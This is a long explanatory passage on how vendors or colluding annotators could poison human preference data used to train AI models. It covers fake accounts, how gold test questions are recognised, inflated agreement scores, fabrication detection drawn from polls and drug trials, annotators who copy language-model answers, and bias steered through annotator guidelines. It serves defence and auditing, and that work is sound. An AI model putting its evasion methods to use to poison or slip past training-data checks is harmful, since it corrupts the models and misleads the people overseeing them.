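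When annotators fall ill, resign or skip items, the client should draw their replacements as carefully as it drew the original annotators. In the invented order, the attacker needs two votes on each of 1,000 items, which is only 1.7% of all the labels. If the vendor chooses the replacements, an ordinary-looking replacement rate of 2% could supply all of those votes. The client should also record who failed to complete which item.

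A client that cannot control the assignment can still compare it with chance. If the 50 colluders in the example were assigned items at random, pairs of them would share an item about 300 times in total. If the vendor sent two of them to each of the 1,000 chosen items, the total would be more than 1,100. An excess like this is a reason to investigate, but it proves little on its own, because the client does not know in advance which 50 people to examine and honest specialists will also share items unusually often.

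Random assignment also lets attackers alter some items if they don't mind which ones. If colluders make up 5% of the workforce, they will hold a majority on about 290 of the 40,000 items by chance, and someone who can see the whole project could tell them which ones. Small groups of experts are also vulnerable. If only ten people have the rare qualification a task requires and three of them label each item, two colluders among the ten will both be assigned to 6.7% of the items, giving them a majority on those items.

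### Who the workers are

The calculations above treat e as a share of people, but the client draws from a list of accounts, and one adversary may control many of them. If an adversary controls 300 of 1,000 accounts, it wins on average 216 of 1,000 chosen items with three labels each, even if the client draws fairly. With half of the accounts, it wins half of the items, and additional labels no longer help.

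Security researchers call the creation of many false identities a Sybil attack, a familiar problem in open systems. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) attributes the weakness of crowd-sensing systems, which collect data from the public's devices, to a lack of control over who the workers are. Kurve and colleagues add that false identities can also defeat online reputation scores. A vendor is supposed to solve this problem by recruiting the workers and checking their credentials, but a client that suspects the vendor must then rely on that same vendor for proof of who the workers are.

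The usual ways of detecting false accounts have the same difficulty. Tahmasebian and colleagues note that these methods typically rely on additional information, such as IP addresses and the connections between accounts. When annotators work on the vendor's platform, the vendor collects this information and can edit it. If they log in to the client's tools, the client can see whether several accounts share a device or are never active at the same time. Device evidence is less useful when annotators share an office, since honest annotators may also use the same machines and network.

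The client can also have an independent firm confirm that each account belongs to a different person. This costs money and reduces the workers' privacy, and the vendor may resist if it doesn't want customers to find out who its workers are and hire them directly. The check would stop one person from casting three votes, but a manager could still tell three real workers how to vote.

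## Hidden test questions and how a vendor comes to know them

Majority voting compares annotators with one another, so it fails when colluders cast most of the votes. Gold items are test questions with known answers, mixed unmarked among the real tasks. A false label on a gold item counts as an error even if every other annotator gave the same one. *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2013) describes such items as a common way for companies to measure both workers and data quality. But scores on gold items indicate accuracy on the real tasks only if nobody can tell the two kinds of item apart.

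### What a gold score measures

Suppose, as an illustration, that someone falsifies 2% of the labels at random, and that the batch contains 200 gold items nobody at the vendor recognises. The probability that at least one of them receives a false label is

1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

If the attacker recognises 180 of the 200 items, only 20 still work as tests, and the probability drops to 33%. If the attacker recognises all 200, the probability is zero, and adding more items of the same kind will not raise it.

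Even the 98% is less reassuring than it looks, because honest mistakes can hide false labels here, as they can in an audit. If annotators get 5% of gold items wrong by mistake, the client should expect about 10 errors without an attack and about 14 with one, and the count varies by chance by about three either way.

Many buyers only check whether each annotator reaches a pass mark. The default on the crowdwork platform Figure Eight was 70%, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020). That mark keeps most competent annotators and removes those who guess. But an annotator who is normally right 95% of the time could falsify a fifth of their labels without recognising any test questions and still score about 76%.

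Adding gold items helps less than ordinary statistics suggests when annotators aim for the pass mark. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who earns a bonus for passing a test on n gold items and chooses how much effort to make. If effort were fixed, the variance of the pass-or-fail result would shrink exponentially as n grew. But a more precise test also lets the annotator work closer to the pass mark, so the variance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), even under the best contract. Going from 50 gold items to 200 would cut the variance by a factor of about 2.3. The paper models laziness rather than sabotage, but a vendor that knows the pass mark can similarly submit as many false labels as it allows.

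### Why a reused gold set stands out

Gold items are expensive because experts have to settle the answers and buyers pay annotators for labels that add nothing to the dataset. Buyers therefore tend to write a small set and show each item to many annotators, whereas an ordinary item needs only a few labels. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters is Gold*, showed that workers who pool what they have seen can recognise gold items by this difference in frequency.

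The paper's model job has 2,000 ordinary items, each labelled by three workers, and 100 gold items. Every worker starts with a quiz of ten gold items and then sees one gold item on each page of ten. Once 100 workers have taken the quiz, each gold item has appeared ten times on average, while no ordinary item will appear more than three times. The paper puts the chance of recognising a gold item above 99.9% after 50 workers. Counting only quiz appearances gives a lower chance, about 75% after 50 workers and 99% after 100, but the conclusion is the same. Recognition is much harder when the gold set is large and each worker does more of the job. If gold items make up more than 16% of the items and the average worker completes 30 questions, the modelled chance is still below 20% after a quarter of the work.

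Checco and colleagues then replayed the logs of two real jobs in which workers had classified sentences from political texts. The first job had 29,594 judgements from 336 workers, and the second had 76,183 from 230. In the first, the gold items had the same design as ordinary ones, so workers could recognise them only by how often they appeared. The simulated workers all colluded, answering carefully when an item was probably gold and guessing otherwise. Their average accuracy on the gold items never fell below the 70% pass mark, and in some versions of the job they needed only a fifth of the original time. In the second job, where 4.3% of the questions were gold, average accuracy on the gold items eventually fell by only 4%, although the workers were answering just half of the questions properly.

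Smaller groups of colluding workers see fewer repetitions. If M of N workers collude, by the end of the job they can know at most what a fully colluding workforce would know after a fraction M/N of it. With 10% colluding, the time saved would be negligible. Checco and colleagues derived this from the simple assumptions that workers join at random times and stay equally long, and did not test it separately.

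Most of the countermeasures they considered were costly or weak. Raising the share of gold items from 4.4% to 12.4% slowed recognition, but would have added an estimated 54% to the cost of labelling. Collecting more labels for ordinary items, which narrows the difference in frequency between them and gold items, had a limited effect. Always serving the least-used gold item changed accuracy by less than 2.5%, which was not statistically significant. They were more hopeful about keeping productive workers on the job for longer, because fewer people then have to take the opening quiz. However, *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2019) points out that a few dominant annotators can bias the dataset.

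Workers who know which items are test questions do not necessarily neglect the rest. In an experiment by Checco and colleagues, 244 workers judged whether reviews of shoes and clothes mentioned a problem with size or fit. When the researchers flagged every test question, or gold item, workers spent more time on the flagged items, but their accuracy on the others did not fall. Average accuracy per page rose from 79.4% to 87.3%, with no significant change in total time. When the flags were unreliable, accuracy and total time were indistinguishable from those of workers who saw no flags. The workers knew that the flags came from the task's designer, which may have kept them careful, and none of them had a reason to sabotage the data. A leaked gold set therefore does not show that the other labels are bad, but the client can no longer use the gold score to check them.

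### Why a vendor needs no statistics

Colluding workers have to infer which items are hidden test questions, but someone at the vendor can often look them up. According to Appen's *Quality Management*, a lesson for users of its annotation platform, the person who creates a job writes its test questions. The platform then scores the answers, removes people who fall below the accuracy threshold and replaces their judgements. If the client leaves the project to the vendor, the person who writes the questions works for the vendor. If the client writes the questions itself but enters them as test questions on the vendor's platform, the vendor still stores the answers and decides when the questions appear.

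Scale AI's *Navigate Quality Lab* describes a dashboard that lists all the evaluation tasks (Scale's term for gold items), along with individual labellers' answers and accuracy. Staff can also retire tasks there. Managers need a tool like this to find badly written questions, but a dishonest manager could use it to see the entire test.

The known answers may come from the people being tested. Scale AI's *Improve Quality with Training & Evaluation Tasks* explains that a project can turn annotators' finished work into evaluation tasks when an auditor approves or corrects it. This is cheap, and the resulting evaluation tasks look like ordinary ones. But if a dishonest auditor approves a false label, that label becomes the expected answer, and honest annotators who disagree with it get lower accuracy scores. If the platform automatically removes low scorers, these tasks could eventually get honest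 annotators removed from the project.

*Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing*, a 2022 survey, describes a method that uses gold items to find groups of false accounts controlled by one person. It notes that this person may recognise the gold items and evade detection.

### Gold items that the client plants

The client can plant its own gold items instead of relying on the vendor's. It sends them through the same channel as everything else, without giving the vendor the answers or saying that the test items exist. The client can do this when it supplies the material, as NVIDIA did for its larger order of preference data, but not in the same way when the vendor writes the prompts, because the client then sends no items among which to hide the tests.

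A vendor has no list of these items, but it sees every item that every annotator receives, in every batch, so it can detect any repetition. In the calculation above, this corresponds to a colluding share of 100%. *MultiProSE*, an Arabic dataset from 2025, shows how quickly items can repeat under an ordinary procedure. The project set aside about 400 gold texts and mixed 100 randomly chosen ones into each round of annotation. On average, 25 of the gold texts in one round would reappear in the next, and after four rounds about two-thirds of the set would have appeared at least once. This design was reasonable for a project with three annotators and no reason to suspect anybody, but it would be unsuitable for a client that distrusts its vendor.

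Appen's *Designating Test Questions for Quiz or Work Mode with Gold Pool* recommends writing new test questions for each batch and deactivating the old ones. To guard against a compromised vendor, the client must also send each gold item only once, to no more people than an ordinary item. Testing each annotator this way is seldom affordable because it requires so many gold items. In the invented order of 40,000 items with three labels each, shared among 1,000 annotators, testing every annotator on 20 gold items requires 20,000 answers. At three answers per item, the client would have to write nearly 6,700 gold items, whereas a reused set of 100 could have done the same job. Testing only the delivery as a whole is affordable, since 200 single-use items are enough for the 98% in the first example and add 600 labels to the order's 120,000.

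A vendor may also immediately recognise gold items that come from a different source than the real tasks, such as a question from an old benchmark or an answer by a model that appears nowhere else in the order. Liu and colleagues recommend drawing gold items from the same pool as the real tasks. They select the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident, and suggest that human experts check the selection. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model agreed with the recorded human choice for more than 90% of the pairs in the tenth where it was most confident.

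In an experiment with 90 annotators, Liu and colleagues compared these disguised items with questions that openly told people which option to select. They divided the annotators into those who answered every test question correctly and those who missed at least one. The difference in accuracy on the ordinary items was larger when the test questions were disguised, so the disguised ones were better at identifying careful annotators. Matching the source takes expert time, because somebody has to confirm the answers before the batch goes out, and it doesn't hide the items completely. If all of them come from the easiest tenth of the pool, a vendor can pass every one by labelling easy items honestly.

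Feedback can also reveal test questions. On the platform used for the clothing-review experiment, a worker who missed a gold item immediately saw the correct answer and so learned that the item was a test. Appen's *Test Question Creation Interface* offers a setting that hides the answer to prevent this. A client that planted its own items has to be just as careful with the vendor, because listing the errors in a rejected batch reveals those items and makes them unusable for later tests. Giving the vendor only an overall score reveals much less.

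The safest course is to withhold item-level results until the vendor has delivered the whole order, but poor annotators then keep making the same mistakes for weeks. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* reports a 7% improvement in the accuracy of boxes drawn around objects in images when workers received openly marked gold items. A client can keep most of this benefit by using one set of items for teaching, with immediate feedback, and a separate set for measurement that it tells the vendor nothing about.

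### Questions without a clear answer

Gold items leave part of the data untested even when nobody recognises them, because each needs an answer that competent people agree on. Liu and colleagues note that when honest opinion on a pair of answers is evenly divided, nobody can tell a considered choice from a random one. Google's patent application *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* therefore proposes removing items that prove "too subjective" from the gold set. This is fairer to annotators, who might otherwise lose work over a legitimate opinion, but the gold set then covers disputed topics poorly or not at all. An attacker who wants a model to favour a party, a company or a country would probably alter labels on those topics.

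Suppose 400 of the 40,000 items in the invented order concern one disputed subject, and the attacker falsifies 200 of them, or 0.5% of the order. If the client could draw 200 gold items at random from the whole order, there would be a 63% chance of including at least one falsified item. If the client leaves out the disputed subject because the answers are unclear, the chance is zero, however many gold items it uses. Rare subjects have a similar problem even when the answers are clear. A random set of 200 gold items would contain on average one item from a subject that makes up 0.5% of the order, and an attacker may need to falsify only part of that subject.

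The client can reduce this gap by writing gold items for sensitive subjects. For example, it can pair two answers about a controversial politician, one of which gets a date or a vote count wrong. Under the instructions, the accurate answer is better, whatever the annotator thinks of the politician. Such items would expose an attacker who always favours one side, but not one who penalises factual errors correctly and biases only the close judgements. The client also has to guess which subjects an attacker would choose, and a sudden cluster of questions about one politician may look like a test.

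A client can compare gold scores with the results of audits of items it picks only after delivery. Lower accuracy in the audits is usually explained by the gold items being too easy, but it could also mean that the vendor recognises them. Scale AI advises adding harder gold items when the two results disagree, which would not solve the problem of recognition if the vendor could recognise the new items too.

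## Agreement scores and quality reports

Gold items are of little use on disputed questions, so buyers mostly rely on inter-annotator agreement, which anyone can calculate without knowing the right answers.

### How to calculate agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two people screen answers for harmful content, and each marks a random 5% as harmful without reading anything. They will still agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the answers.

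Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. For the two careless screeners, p_o and p_e are both 90.5%, so kappa is 0.

In the next example, also invented, two annotators judge 100 pairs of answers.

| | Second annotator prefers A | Second annotator prefers B |
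|---|---|---|
| First annotator prefers A | 45 | 15 |
| First annotator prefers B | 10 | 30 |

The two annotators agree on 75 of 100 pairs, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.75. The first annotator prefers A 60% of the time and the second 55%, so by chance both would prefer A on 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of the pairs and B on 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%. The expected chance agreement, p_e, is therefore 0.51, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.49.

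Now suppose both annotators follow a dishonest manager's orders and pick the worse answer in every pair.

| | Second annotator prefers A | Second annotator prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator prefers A | 40 | 0 |
| First annotator prefers B | 0 | 60 |

Raw agreement is 1, chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and kappa is 0.48 / 0.48 = 1. The score is perfect even though all 100 labels are wrong, because kappa measures only consistency and its formula doesn't include the correct answers.

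An attacker would more likely falsify only a few labels. If the annotators in the first table worked honestly on 99% of a large batch and gave the same false label on the other 1%, kappa would rise from 0.490 to about 0.495, so the poisoned batch would score slightly better than an honest one.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

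Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, so it suits large projects where few people label the same items. Like weighted versions of kappa, it can count a one-point difference on a rating scale as a smaller disagreement than a four-point one. For the two tables above, alpha is also about 0.49 and 1, so it has the same limitation.

### Agreement in real preference data

Honest people often disagree about which answer is better. In their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the labellers who made the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found only about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. If there are two equally common labels, these figures correspond to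 kappas of roughly 0.45 and 0.26.

NVIDIA's more recent kappas of 0.791 and 0.89 are higher, but they are weighted to give partial credit for near misses on a rating scale, so they are not directly comparable with the older figures.

An agreement score far above those of similar projects is worth questioning. If every annotator had the same chance of picking the more popular answer in each pair, 73% agreement would mean they picked it about 84% of the time. For 95% agreement, they would have to pick it 97% of the time, which is hard to believe when the choice is a matter of taste.

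High agreement can have innocent explanations. The pairs may be easy, the questions may have factual answers, or the annotators may be well trained. The most common explanation may be filtering. NVIDIA's rule of keeping the three closest scores, for example, raises any agreement figure calculated afterwards. If five annotators chose between only two labels, at least three labels would always match, so the three kept would agree perfectly even if every annotator had flipped a coin. A client should therefore first ask which labels were removed before agreement was calculated.

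### What would expose a misleading report

An agreement score may be calculated correctly, but on labels that the annotators coordinated or on a subset that somebody chose because its labels agreed. Somebody may also have invented the score or the labels. Detailed records help against some of these problems much more than others.

| What happened | Raw labels | Timestamps | Worker identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
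| True score, coordinated labels | Confirm the score | May show matching labels entered in bursts | May show the same people agreeing unusually often |
| Score from a chosen subset | Expose it if the client can count what is missing | May show gaps in a worker's day | May show people whose labels have disappeared |
| Invented score, real labels | Expose it at once | Add little | Add little |
| Invented labels | Reproduce the score, but may contain traces of fabrication | Expose it if the client's own software recorded the work | Expose it if the client can contact the workers |

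Coordinated labels are the hardest to expose because nothing in the report is false. Real people entered those labels at the recorded times. Bursts of matching labels may only mean that a team works in shifts. A more direct check is to have other people relabel some of the items.

Reporting only a chosen subset of pairs can greatly raise the agreement score. If someone deletes 15 of the 25 disputed pairs from the first table, in proportion, kappa rises from 0.49 to 0.76. A client that recalculates kappa from the remaining 85 pairs will also get 0.76. It can discover the deletion only if it knows how many pairs it ordered and asks for every label, including the rejected ones. Deletion is not suspicious in itself, since honest vendors also filter their data.

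If the labels are real and only the agreement score is false, recalculating the score from the labels will expose it. Invented labels are harder to detect, because whoever invents them can usually invent the timestamps and identifiers too. But data that people invent often lack the irregularities of real data, and investigators in other fields have caught contractors by looking for this.

### Fabricated opinion polls

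Research 2000, a US polling firm, supplied weekly polls to the political website Daily Kos for about a year and a half. Daily Kos dropped the firm in June 2010, after another site rated it among the least accurate pollsters. In *R2K polls*, Grebner, Weissman and Weissman then examined the published tables and found three anomalies.

The first concerned odd and even numbers. If 43% of men approve of a politician, the percentage of women who approve is still about as likely to be even as odd, so the two percentages should both be odd or both be even about half the time. They matched in this way in 776 of 778 cases. The probability of this happening by chance is less than 1 in 10^228.

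The figures also varied too little. Grebner and colleagues compared Barack Obama's net approval among independents with his net approval among supporters of smaller parties. With such small samples, sampling error alone should have given the difference a variance of about 80, but the reported variance over 60 weeks was about 10.

Finally, the weekly results often moved up or down by one point but rarely stayed the same. People who try to make up random sequences typically avoid repeating a number, but real polling does not produce this pattern.

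Romenesko, in *Daily Kos accuses Research 2000 of fabricating or manipulating poll data*, reported that the firm's president insisted it had conducted every poll properly. Grebner and colleagues claimed only that the firm's numbers "could not accurately describe random polls", not that they knew how the numbers were produced. Traugott, in *Reading the 2026 Polls*, states that the firm conducted no interviews at all, but these statistics cannot show that.

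Commentators had praised Research 2000 for publishing detailed breakdowns, and those breakdowns revealed signs that its polling data was fabricated. A single headline percentage would have revealed much less, so a client has good reason to demand detailed breakdowns from a vendor as well as an overall agreement score.

A client can also check whether weekly scores vary as much as they should. For example, if each report covers 400 pairs and annotators really agree on 75% of them, the reported figure should typically be about two points above or below 75%. The chance of ten reports in a row falling within one point of 75% would be about 1 in 10,000. However, a vendor that honestly corrects each batch until it reaches a target of 75% would produce the same steady figures.

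### The dispute over duplicate interviews

Another way to fabricate data is to copy real records and change a few answers. Kuriakose and Robbins (2015) proposed a test for this in surveys in *Don't Get Duped*. The test flags a survey if more than 5% of respondents match another respondent on more than 85% of the questions. They applied it to 1,008 national surveys with more than 1.2 million observations, and it flagged nearly one in five (*Can you trust international surveys*, 2016).

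The 85% threshold came partly from simulations with 1,000 respondents and 100 yes-or-no questions, in which no two respondents' answers matched above that level. In *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys*, a reply from the Pew Research Center, Simmons, Mercer and colleagues (2016) noted that these simulations apparently made both answers to every question equally likely, whereas real surveys include questions on which most people agree. When they simulated fraud-free surveys in which some answers were more popular than others, 15% of respondents had a close match in the median 60-question survey, and 91% did in the median 20-question survey.

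Pew also tried the threshold on four of its own US telephone surveys, which it had little reason to suspect because supervisors had monitored the interviews live. Between 12% and 39% of respondents counted as close matches, so the test would have flagged all four. In a separate survey on religion, the share was 39% among Mormons but 1% among Jews, because some groups hold more uniform views. Pew had an interest in the outcome, since the 1,008 surveys included some of its own, but its argument is convincing. Whether a survey crosses the threshold depends heavily on how many questions it asks, how many possible answers they have and how similar the respondents are.

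In Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016), Robbins replied that a flag was only a sign of possible fraud. He said the test had already found fabricated interviews in one country's survey for the Arab Barometer, a project he directs. He suspected interviewers and local contractors, and saw the organisations that commissioned the surveys as victims.

The threshold would work badly on preference data, where two annotators may share only a few items and each item has two possible answers. Suppose honest annotators agree on 75% of items. Two who share 20 items have about a 9% chance of matching on more than 85% of them, and the chance falls below 1% if they share 100.

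### Fabricated drug-trial data

Makers of generic drugs hire contract laboratories to show that their products reach the blood in the same way as the originals. In 2021 the US drug regulator, the FDA, wrote to one of them, Panexcell in India, about results the agency considered falsified.

In one study of 24 volunteers, the generic drug's peak concentration averaged 71% of the original's in the first 12 and 142% in the last 12. Each half failed the equivalence test, but together they averaged 100.5% and passed. In another study, several pairs of volunteers had nearly identical concentration curves, which suggested that the laboratory had substituted samples. The FDA found similar anomalies in eleven more studies.

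Panexcell answered that the results were within normal variation. The FDA replied that its concern was the "lack of expected variation". The laboratory had also remeasured some samples and got consistent results. That consistency could not show whose blood it had measured, and agreement scores have the same limitation.

Panexcell then removed the suspicious volunteers from the data and recalculated the results, which still passed. The FDA did not accept this, because deleting the anomalies did not explain how they had arisen or why the remaining data should be trusted. The agency rejected every study the laboratory had ever conducted. A client should be equally wary of a vendor that offers to delete questionable labels and resend the batch.

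Regulators have found other cases in a similar way. In its *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024), the FDA told drug makers to repeat Synapse Labs' studies elsewhere after anomalies in the submitted data indicated falsification. At Raptim Research, the agency found nearly identical results from skin samples in different studies, according to RAPS's *FDA uncovers significant data integrity concerns*. A client could compare a vendor's batches in the same way.

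In slides on its inspections, the FDA says it first looks for anomalies in the submitted data, then asks the laboratory on site for every subject's concentration profile. BEBAC (2024), a consultancy for such studies, lists several programs that search for fraud, but says the ideal situation is a whistleblower who gives inspectors details.

### How often the tests accuse honest people

Such tests have no general false-alarm rate, because the rate depends on what honest data look like. Fuglsang, Dogra and Sharma (2024) note in *Evaluation of Incurred Subject Period Re-analysis (ISPR) as a Tool* that duplicate profiles have led to the loss of hundreds of marketing authorisations, yet no formal test exists for telling a copied profile from a natural coincidence.

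Some methods have known error rates under particular conditions. The review *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* describes a method that looks for hospitals with fabricated data in a clinical trial. The method's median false-alarm rate was below 10% in every scenario. With some settings, it always flagged the fraudulent hospital and wrongly flagged only 2% of the others.

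*Unusual outcome variances as a method to identify potentially problematic clinical trials* tests whether patients' results vary by a suspicious amount. In simulations of honest trials, the test wrongly flagged about 8% of trials with 20 patients per group in simple cases, and 1% or fewer of those with 250 per group. In one extreme case, where half of the patients responded very differently to the treatment, it flagged 31% of the small trials.

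Even with a 2% false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false. Suppose a client checks 200 deliveries, two of them fabricated, with a test that always catches fabrication and wrongly flags 2% of honest deliveries. The client should expect about six alarms, four of them false. At a 10% rate, there would be about 20 false alarms and two true ones. Before accusing anybody, a sensible client would ask for the original records and have other people repeat some of the work.

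Passing these tests is also weak evidence of honesty. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that invented patient records can be statistically plausible. The known cases are those in which the fabricator made visible mistakes. The tests are even weaker against targeted poisoning, because an attacker who alters 0.5% of a genuine dataset leaves nearly all of its natural variation intact.

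### Annotators who ask a language model

Unusually high agreement can also occur when annotators secretly consult the same language model, even if they have never met and none of them intends to harm the client.

Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that multiple contractors had lost their jobs for using AI in work meant to improve OpenAI's models. One contractor said that people did it "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and described needing "a little boost" in joyless work. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, which told him that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. Cox does not say how many contractors were dismissed, so his report does not establish how common the problem is.

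Copying affects majority voting in the same way as collusion. For example, if 30% of annotators copy the same model's choice on every item, the copied labels will be the majority on about a fifth of items with three labels each. If that model favours long answers, the final labels on those items will too, and the reward model will learn this bias as a human preference.

The copying would be hard to detect from the agreement score. If all other pairs of annotators agree 75% of the time, it raises average agreement only to about 77%. If 80% of annotators copied, agreement would reach 91%, which a client might well mistake for a sign of good work.

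Reviewers have no dependable way to catch copying. According to an internal document Cox obtained, they must not use AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable, and should instead judge the overall pattern of an annotator's work. Contractors told him they look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and very fast completion. Most of these signs are useless when an annotator only chooses between two answers.

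To detect annotators who copy answers from an AI model, the client can run popular models on the same items and look for annotators who repeat a model's mistakes. Shared correct answers are weak evidence of copying, since a competent person would give them too. The client needs independently established answers to identify the mistakes, and a match still does not show whether the annotator was taking a shortcut or deliberately attacking the data.

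Cox also spoke to a contractor who had sometimes chosen answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training of various companies' models. One person doing this may stand out because it lowers agreement, whereas people who copy a model's answers raise agreement. A vendor that removes only annotators who disagree with the rest would tend to keep the copiers. If it dismisses them later, the labels they delivered remain in the data, and the client can find those labels only if it has the worker identifiers.

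## Instructions, training and calibration of annotators

Annotators who copy the same language model unintentionally bias the labels in the same direction. Training by the vendor can have the same effect, and at a compromised vendor someone can choose the bias. The annotators can conscientiously follow their training without knowing of any plan.

A vendor can influence how annotators judge answers because a client's instructions never settle every case. Suppose the instructions are to prefer the more helpful answer unless it is unsafe, and a user asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous. One answer gives the figure with a warning, and the other only advises calling a doctor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the training methods, notes that people may prefer caution in safety-critical domains but dislike it in casual conversation, so either choice is defensible.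 Annotators still need a rule for such cases, and the vendor often supplies it.

A trainer may teach the rule through examples, or an entrance test may count only one of the choices as correct. Later, a team lead answers questions about it, a reviewer sends back labels that break it, and calibration sessions spread it to the whole team. Honest vendors also do all of this, and clients want them to, because inconsistent labels make poor training data.

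### How the quality score can rise as the labels shift

In a hypothetical annotation order, 20% of the items are ambiguous, and annotators choose the cautious answer on half of them. Training raises that share to 80%, which changes 30% of the labels on ambiguous items, or 6% of all labels.

Agreement on the ambiguous items rises from 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% to 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%.

| | Before training | After training |
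|---|---|---|
| Cautious choices on ambiguous items | 50% | 80% |
| Agreement on ambiguous items | 50% | 68% |
| Agreement on clear items | 95% | 95% |
| Overall agreement | 86% | 89.6% |

The client sees better agreement and may praise the vendor for it. Majority voting makes the shift larger. With three labels per item, the cautious answer wins on about 90% of the ambiguous items instead of 50%, which changes about 8% of the merged labels.

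A narrower shift would hardly show. If an order of 40,000 items contains only 400 ambiguous ones, all about one politician, the same training changes 0.3% of the labels and raises overall agreement by less than 0.2 percentage points.

An entrance test can produce the same shift without any training. Suppose half of the applicants always choose the cautious answer on ambiguous items and the other half never do. If the test passes 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, the resulting workforce will choose the cautious answer on ambiguous items 80% of the time.

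### Experiments on instructions

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which records what annotators themselves believe, from prescriptive annotation, which has them apply one belief set out in guidelines. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three equal groups and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The group asked for personal feelings reached 73.9% agreement, with a kappa of 0.20. The group given a short definition of hate speech did no better, at 72.5% and 0.15. The group given detailed guidelines reached 93.7% and 0.78.

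Annotators apparently used their own judgement when given the short definition, but the detailed rules largely replaced that judgement. Whoever writes the rules therefore has considerable influence over the labels. However, the experiment did not compare two conflicting sets of detailed rules, so it doesn't measure how far someone could push the labels in a chosen direction.

*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) offers evidence that the examples in instructions shape what annotators write. It examined 14 datasets, mostly for question answering, that crowdworkers had written after reading a few examples. On average, about 73% of the examples followed their dataset's dominant wording pattern, and so did about 61% of the items the workers wrote. In some datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' items than in the examples. In one, about 36% of the examples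 asked "What is the name", or something close to it, compared with about 59% of the collected questions.

Part of this similarity could come from the tasks themselves, since a question about duration naturally begins with "how long". Parmar and colleagues therefore asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples. "How long" questions made up 38% of those written without examples and 68% of those written with them. For the naming pattern, the share rose from 8% to 32%. The experiment was tiny, and the students wrote questions instead of choosing between answers, but the shifts were large even though nobody was trying to steer the students.

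The bias also affected the test sets, because workers wrote them under the same instructions. After training on the full data, the smaller models scored about 7% lower on test questions that did not follow the pattern, and the larger ones about 3% lower. A client that tests its model on labels from the same vendor could similarly miss a shift present in both the training and test data.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested ways to bring people's choices closer to what a learning algorithm assumes about them, such as training people or changing only the question. Changing the question helped, but the effect was statistically significant only in some settings. The tasks mainly involved comparing sequences of actions, so the results may not carry over fully to chatbot answers. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) found that changes to a rating rubric could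 also shift the preferences of AI judges, even without a deliberate search for a harmful version.

### Who settles doubts at an annotation company

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) describes fieldwork at two image-annotation companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, supported by 24 interviews. In one project in Sofia, annotators marked damage on photographs of cars. The client had sent step-by-step instructions with example pictures. The annotation company's founder explained them in English, and a colleague, Ali, translated for annotators who knew little English. Ali also selected the annotators, answered their questions by chat and reviewed their work daily. When annotators labelled pictures inconsistently, he called them into the office for what the founder called "alignment meetings".

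Nothing suggests that Ali misused this position, and he didn't know what the client was building. But someone in the same role could change how annotators apply a rule without editing the client's document.

At both companies, annotators usually took doubts to their superiors instead of discussing them with one another. In Buenos Aires, a question could pass from an annotator to a reviewer, a team leader, the quality department and finally the client. After a client overruled her on an earlier project, one reviewer concluded that she "had been wrong all along". The study mostly found clients imposing their interpretations, not vendors subverting them. Still, an annotator several steps away from the client can rarely check who made a ruling, and the companies kept little record of how they reached such decisions.

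*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) draws on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews, mainly with workers at an Argentine outsourcing company and on three platforms operating in Venezuela. Some documents included warnings of bans or unpaid work, which encouraged workers to obey without asking questions. Workers who struggled with English used Google Translate or guides that colleagues had written in Spanish. These guides can be very helpful, but a client that checks only its own document will never see them.

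Both studies took place before chatbots became the industry's main business and dealt largely with poorly paid workers. A lawyer or programmer hired through an expert marketplace may be more willing to question a strange rule.

### Guidelines that changed or leaked

In recent cases, developers and their contractors have often changed instructions, sometimes on politically sensitive subjects. None of these cases is evidence of a compromised vendor.

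xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used examples to teach annotators it employed directly how to settle disputed questions. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'*, published in February 2025, describes an onboarding document with ten priorities for rating answers by the chatbot Grok. The document labelled sample answers as either "a shining example of what Grok should be" or a violation of the company's principles. It required "a hard yes" to the question of whether racism can affect white people. Four workers told Business Insider that the training seemed to heavily favour right-wing beliefs, and one thought it was designed to filter out people with more left-leaning views. Another worker, with previous industry experience, called it "very normal work". xAI was entitled to choose its own product's style, but a vendor could use the same kind of document to teach rules its client never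 approved.

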